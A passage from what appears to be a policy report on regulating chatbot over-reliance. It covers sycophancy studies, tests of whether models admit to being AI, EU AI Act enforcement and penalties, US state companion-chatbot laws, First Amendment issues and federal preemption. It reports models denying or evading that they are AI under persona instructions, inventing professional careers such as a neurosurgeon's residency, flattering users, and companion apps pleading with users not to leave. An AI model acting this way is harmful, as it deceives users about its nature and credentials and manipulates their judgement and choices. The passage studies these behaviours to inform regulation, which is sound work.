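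It is also unclear who was right in the live chats, because nobody had judged those disputes. Some participants may have been entitled to feel wronged, and a chatbot that talked those participants into apologising would have misled them too. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because forum readers had agreed that the person was at fault, although their verdict is one online community's opinion.

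Making a chatbot less sycophantic may not reduce reliance on it. People may follow a critical chatbot as readily as a flattering one, in which case their decisions would improve only because the advice did. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Providers might therefore improve the advice by training models to bring up the other person and consider their view, which they could do without making the models hostile.

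Users are unlikely to demand less agreeable replies. Participants rated the quality of agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chat and one of the imagined disputes, they were 13% more willing to ask the same adviser again.

### What the laws aim at

Of the features a law could target, the best evidence of an effect on people's judgement is for systems that agree with users who are wrong. There is better evidence on over-reliance in the strict sense for systems that express doubt, because the experiments on it used questions with right and wrong answers, but the results depend heavily on how and where the doubt appears. The evidence that human-like cues increase over-reliance is weak.

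| What a rule could restrict | Effect in experiments | Current laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like name, picture or tone | The system seems more human, with little or no clear effect on reliance | Mostly notices; few laws forbid a particular cue |
| Unjustified confidence | Doubt can reduce reliance on wrong answers, and sometimes on right ones | Bans on false claims to be a health professional |
| Agreement with users who are wrong | Large differences in how people judge their own conduct | China's ban on pandering that causes dependence; some US limits on manipulating minors |

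If current laws are meant to reduce over-reliance, they largely have these priorities backwards. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues called sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm". China's ban on pandering, in force since July, is only a partial exception.

Bans on false credentials fit the evidence better than limits on names or photos. If people rely on systems that seem competent, a false claim to be a licensed therapist is a more plausible cause of over-reliance than the name David. This is an inference from the trivia experiment, and none of these studies tested a false credential.

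There may still be good reasons to limit human-like cues in companion chatbots. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people wrote more to the more human-like chatbot, and more conversation may be harmful for someone who already spends every evening talking to one. None of these experiments followed people for months or measured dependence. A legislator who wants to stop chatbots from saying "I missed you" can argue that the statement is false or that it may encourage attachment, but has little evidence that the ban would make anyone better at rejecting wrong advice.

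## Which duty can be enforced, and who bears its cost

Regulators can check training and notice duties far more easily than limits on how a chatbot behaves. An employer can produce records of its AI training, and anyone can see whether a notice appears on a screen, but an inspector enforcing a limit on conduct has to find out how the chatbot behaves across many conversations. This is a problem for lawmakers because, in experiments, a chatbot's agreement with users affected their judgement much more than any notice did.

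### What an inspector can check

Because Article 4 does not guarantee any level of literacy, an inspector has to judge an employer mainly by its training records. The Bundesnetzagentur says that organisations' decisions about training should be "plausible and understandable", so an inspector could object to a course unrelated to the systems the staff use. The agency adds that compliance does not depend on regular advance checks by the authorities.

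Checking a notice in an app takes minutes, but many AI systems have no app of their own. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues point out in *Disclosure By Design* (2026) that companies now build AI into phone lines, messaging services and other firms' websites. There may be no central platform to inspect, and the businesses involved may be in several countries.

Conduct is even harder to check, because a chatbot does not respond the same way every time. Suppose a companion chatbot has a 1% chance of pleading with users to stay each time they try to leave. An inspector who tried to leave 100 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Software can run that many conversations cheaply, but someone has to decide which situations to test, and legislators or courts have to decide whether one lapse in 100 is a breach.

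### Whether models admit to being AI

Researchers have tested one conduct rule in detail, which is that a system should admit to being AI when someone asks. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked six models, including GPT-4o, 20 versions of the question. Before each question, the model received one of 35 sets of background instructions, like those a company writes when it builds a product on a model. The researchers ran each combination of question and instructions ten times, which produced 7,000 written answers per model.

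When told only to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When told to play a human character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most models disclosed it less than 50% of the time. When the instructions also forbade saying they were AI, every model's disclosure rate fell below 1.5%. Adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to instructions that still forbade disclosure left the rate below 25%.

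A model told to act as a human expert may also invent a career. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 downloadable models four such roles and asked each model four questions about its expertise, including how it had acquired its knowledge. Another AI model judged whether each answer revealed that the speaker was an AI. At least 99.8% of answers did when the models had no professional role, compared with an average of 36.2% when they had one. The rate ranged from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. One model in the neurosurgeon role described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

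Diep never directly asked the models whether they were AI, so these figures do not measure how often the models would break a rule about direct questions. But a patient who heard about the residency would have little reason to ask. In a separate test of the neurosurgeon role, the instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A company can therefore make its product more honest with one well-chosen sentence, but it has to check the result, because the effect varied widely between models and some disclosed less often.

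*RealityTest* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, used questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who were asked what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with a human or an AI in situations such as a customer service call or a dating app. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions about this. Another 18% were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", and 11% were requests for something that might expose an AI, such as a video call. More than a third did not test the other party, partly because some participants misunderstood the task.

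The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models in realistic roles. The text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. The instruction "Never say you are AI" lowered even the best models' rates to between 3% and 27%. Evasive answers counted as failures, so a low rate does not mean a model usually claimed to be human. Models released since then may do better.

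An inspector learns very little from asking "Are you a bot?" once and getting an honest answer. She has to test the finished product, because the same model may answer honestly in one company's app and evasively in another's. She also has to word the question in many ways and ask it during some long conversations, since *RealityTest* found that 20 earlier exchanges could make a model's answers more or less honest, depending on the subject.

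A company that tells its chatbot never to admit to being AI has to write that instruction somewhere. A regulator may be able to read it, which is much quicker than grading thousands of answers. Under the AI Act, regulators also consider whether a breach was intentional when they set a fine, and the instruction would be strong evidence that it was.

The tests also show a weakness in Utah's disclosure-on-request rule, which depends on the user making a clear request. Someone who asks a helpdesk chatbot whether it is married has probably not made one. Wiley Connect reports that a Utah business can avoid penalties for failing to answer a clear request if its AI discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout, which gives businesses a reason to disclose without waiting to be asked.

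### Who can impose a penalty

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change this date.

The amended penalty rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, cap fines for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms and to somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

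Article 4 does not carry this fine. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 4, which can include fines and warnings. The same failure to train staff might therefore bring a fine in one country and a warning in another.

Some of the largest AI companies are an exception. Under the regulation that Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in July 2026, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can impose the €15 million or 3% fine for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed". On that wording, a major chatbot developer that did nothing about its staff's AI literacy could face the same maximum fine as one that left out a notice.

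| Duty | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, most organisations | National authority | Each member state decides |
| Article 4, providers under the AI Office | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Article 50 | National authority or AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York's companion law | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| Oregon's companion law, from January 2027 | Users who suffer a loss | $1,000 per violation |

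The AI Office has powers well suited to checking conduct. It can enter a company's premises, order access to an AI system and demand explanations of how it works. If a company refuses to comply with a decision, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But a small company that builds a companion on someone else's model will usually answer to a national authority. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the 2026 regulation that countries were late in setting up their AI governance arrangements.

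Four months of enforcement is too short to show how regulators will use these powers. A public record should build up, because the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies, and member states must report their fines to the Commission every year.

In the United States, several states also let users sue. Oregon's law will allow damages of $1,000 per violation from January 2027, according to Orrick. If a companion app left out a required notice for 10,000 users and each omission counted as one violation, damages could in theory reach $10 million. However, Wiley Connect reports that a user must have suffered an "ascertainable loss" to sue. A person who already knew she was talking to software loses nothing when the notice is missing. Someone who bought a subscription believing that a human would reply would have a better case.

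California and Washington also allow private lawsuits, and California requires an "injury in fact". Lawsuits can enforce the law where a state has few inspectors, but they depend on users noticing a breach. Users can see that a notice is missing, but they cannot easily tell whether a companion pleads with them more than an industry standard allows.

### Who gains and who pays

Employers have their own reasons to train staff. A law firm whose lawyers catch invented cases avoids embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The European Parliament and Council justified softening Article 4 on this ground, arguing that AI literacy should be a priority for organisations "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

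This reasoning works best where the employer suffers the consequences of its mistakes. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of its mistake, so it gains less from good training than society does, which is a reason to keep the duty binding. The reasoning also depends on the employer believing that the training works.

Providers face the opposite incentive when the law restricts how a system behaves. Gausen and colleagues note that companies have an incentive to simulate a person for companionship and role-play, because users want a companion that remembers them, has a consistent personality and responds to their feelings. Companies also benefit from flattery, since it makes people more willing to return.

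Suppose a companion app earns €120 million a year from subscriptions, and 5% of subscribers stay only because it sends them pleading messages when they try to leave. A ban on these messages would cost the company €6 million a year. If the ban carried the same fines as Article 50 and the company had few enough staff to count as a small mid-cap, the maximum fine for a breach would be €3.6 million. A company that cared only about money might keep sending the messages and risk the fine, unless the regulator fined it repeatedly or ordered the app off the market.

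A plain notice creates much less conflict because it costs little and does not seem to put users off. Providers can therefore accept it without much resistance, which makes it easy to enforce but also suggests that it changes little.

Orrick warns that a business that licenses a chatbot may know little about its design and have little control over it, yet many state laws put duties on the business. A small business such as a dental clinic can add a notice to its booking assistant, but it can't retrain the model and has little power to negotiate with a large developer over who pays if the assistant claims to be a dentist. A limit on the chatbot's conduct makes more sense if it also binds the developer.

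### Users and systems that are hard to reach

A rule that works only when users ask or complain will do least for some of the people who most need it. Children may not know they can complain. An isolated adult may not want to report an AI companion she depends on, and there may be nobody else around to notice if it misleads her. The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, which helps such users more than a right to sue does.

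Remedies for overtrust also differ in how much of the user's time they take. When a parent asks a chatbot about a sick child at midnight, a notice to check the answer gives her another task, while making the chatbot more accurate takes none of her time.

Downloadable models pose a problem for every remedy. A fraudster who runs one can leave out the notice. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to train the model itself to be honest about being AI, so that the behaviour remains after the model is downloaded. This goal is still far off, since tests found that one sentence of instructions can usually suppress the behaviour. The researchers suggest several ways to make it more robust, such as training models on attempts to break it, but they did not test those methods.

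They also suggest that public campaigns could teach people to ask whether they are talking to an AI. That would be premature, because if a fraudster has told the model to deny being an AI, the person who asks may get a false answer and trust the caller more than before. It would be safer to teach people to hang up and call back on a number they already know, which works whether the caller is a machine or a person.

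### Are limits on a chatbot's manner paternalistic?

An adult who enjoys an affectionate chatbot, and harms nobody else by using it, can reasonably ask why the state should make it less affectionate. If the state overrides her choice for her own good, it treats her as unable to run her own life.

Philosophers distinguish hard paternalism, which overrides an informed and voluntary choice, from soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary. Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, and it is enough to justify some limits on how AI systems present themselves. A man who follows an app's advice because it claims to be a licensed therapist has not chosen to take advice from an unlicensed program. A companion app that pleads with a user to stay interferes with her decision to leave, so a ban on pleading protects her freedom.

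Flattery is a harder case. Users may not notice its effect on their judgement, even after a warning, so their choice is not fully informed. But nobody has shown that they would give it up if they could see that effect, and some might prefer a friendly voice to an accurate one.

One reply is that the provider has to choose some manner for its chatbot, so without a rule users get whatever the company thinks best for business. The law could require a less flattering default that adults can change, which would still protect the many people who never open the settings. It would do little for the most attached users, who would probably change it back.

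Gausen and colleagues make a similar compromise on disclosure. They prefer a system that stays in character until the user asks directly whether it is an AI, and then answers truthfully. This lets adults enjoy an immersive story and decide when to step out of it. The paternalism objection is therefore strongest against a general ban on warmth for adults, and weak against rules on false credentials or on obstructing people who want to leave.

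### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Companies could use it to challenge both required notices and limits on conduct.

A plain notice has the better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" seems to qualify. The statement New York dropped, that an AI companion is "unable to feel human emotion", would be easier to attack as controversial.

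Even a factual notice needs a justification. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a notice that California required from unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm. A chatbot company could cite the experiments in which a plain AI notice changed nothing. The state could answer that it aims to prevent deception about who is speaking, and that it doesn't also have to prove an effect on reliance. This answer is weaker for a companion chatbot whose users all know it is an AI.

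Limits on what a chatbot may say are harder to defend in court. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means. Bans on flattery or on a chatbot saying "I missed you" could well fall into this category.

States can reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, which should include a false claim to be a licensed therapist. They can also argue that they are regulating a product's design rather than anyone's opinions, and may even argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, so it settles very little. Companies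 can respond that people write the instructions and choose the training that shape what a chatbot says, and that users have a right to receive the output.

The rules most likely to survive a constitutional challenge are therefore mostly notice requirements. A rule against flattery would be among the hardest to defend, even though flattery is the conduct with the clearest effect on users' judgement. A state could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results, although a court might see a disputed score as less factual than a calorie count.

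### Federal attempts to override state laws

State chatbot laws also face federal opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025).

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force dates from 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, which notes that the order does not itself cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains that only an act of Congress, or an agency rule authorised by Congress, can override a state law. The task force's grounds for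 suing are conflict with federal law and unconstitutional burdens on trade between states, according to The Next Web (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill applies to laws "targeting the development of AI models". A law that makes a companion app display a notice would probably survive, because it concerns how a company offers its product. A law that told developers to train models to be less sycophantic would be more likely to be overridden.

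The dispute was still going on in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt since the executive order.

Children's protections look safer than those for adults. The order calls for a federal law that would replace conflicting state laws but leave room for state rules on child safety. Most US limits on manipulative chatbots apply only to minors, so they might fall within that exception. The exception would not cover the notices that Washington State will require for adults from January.
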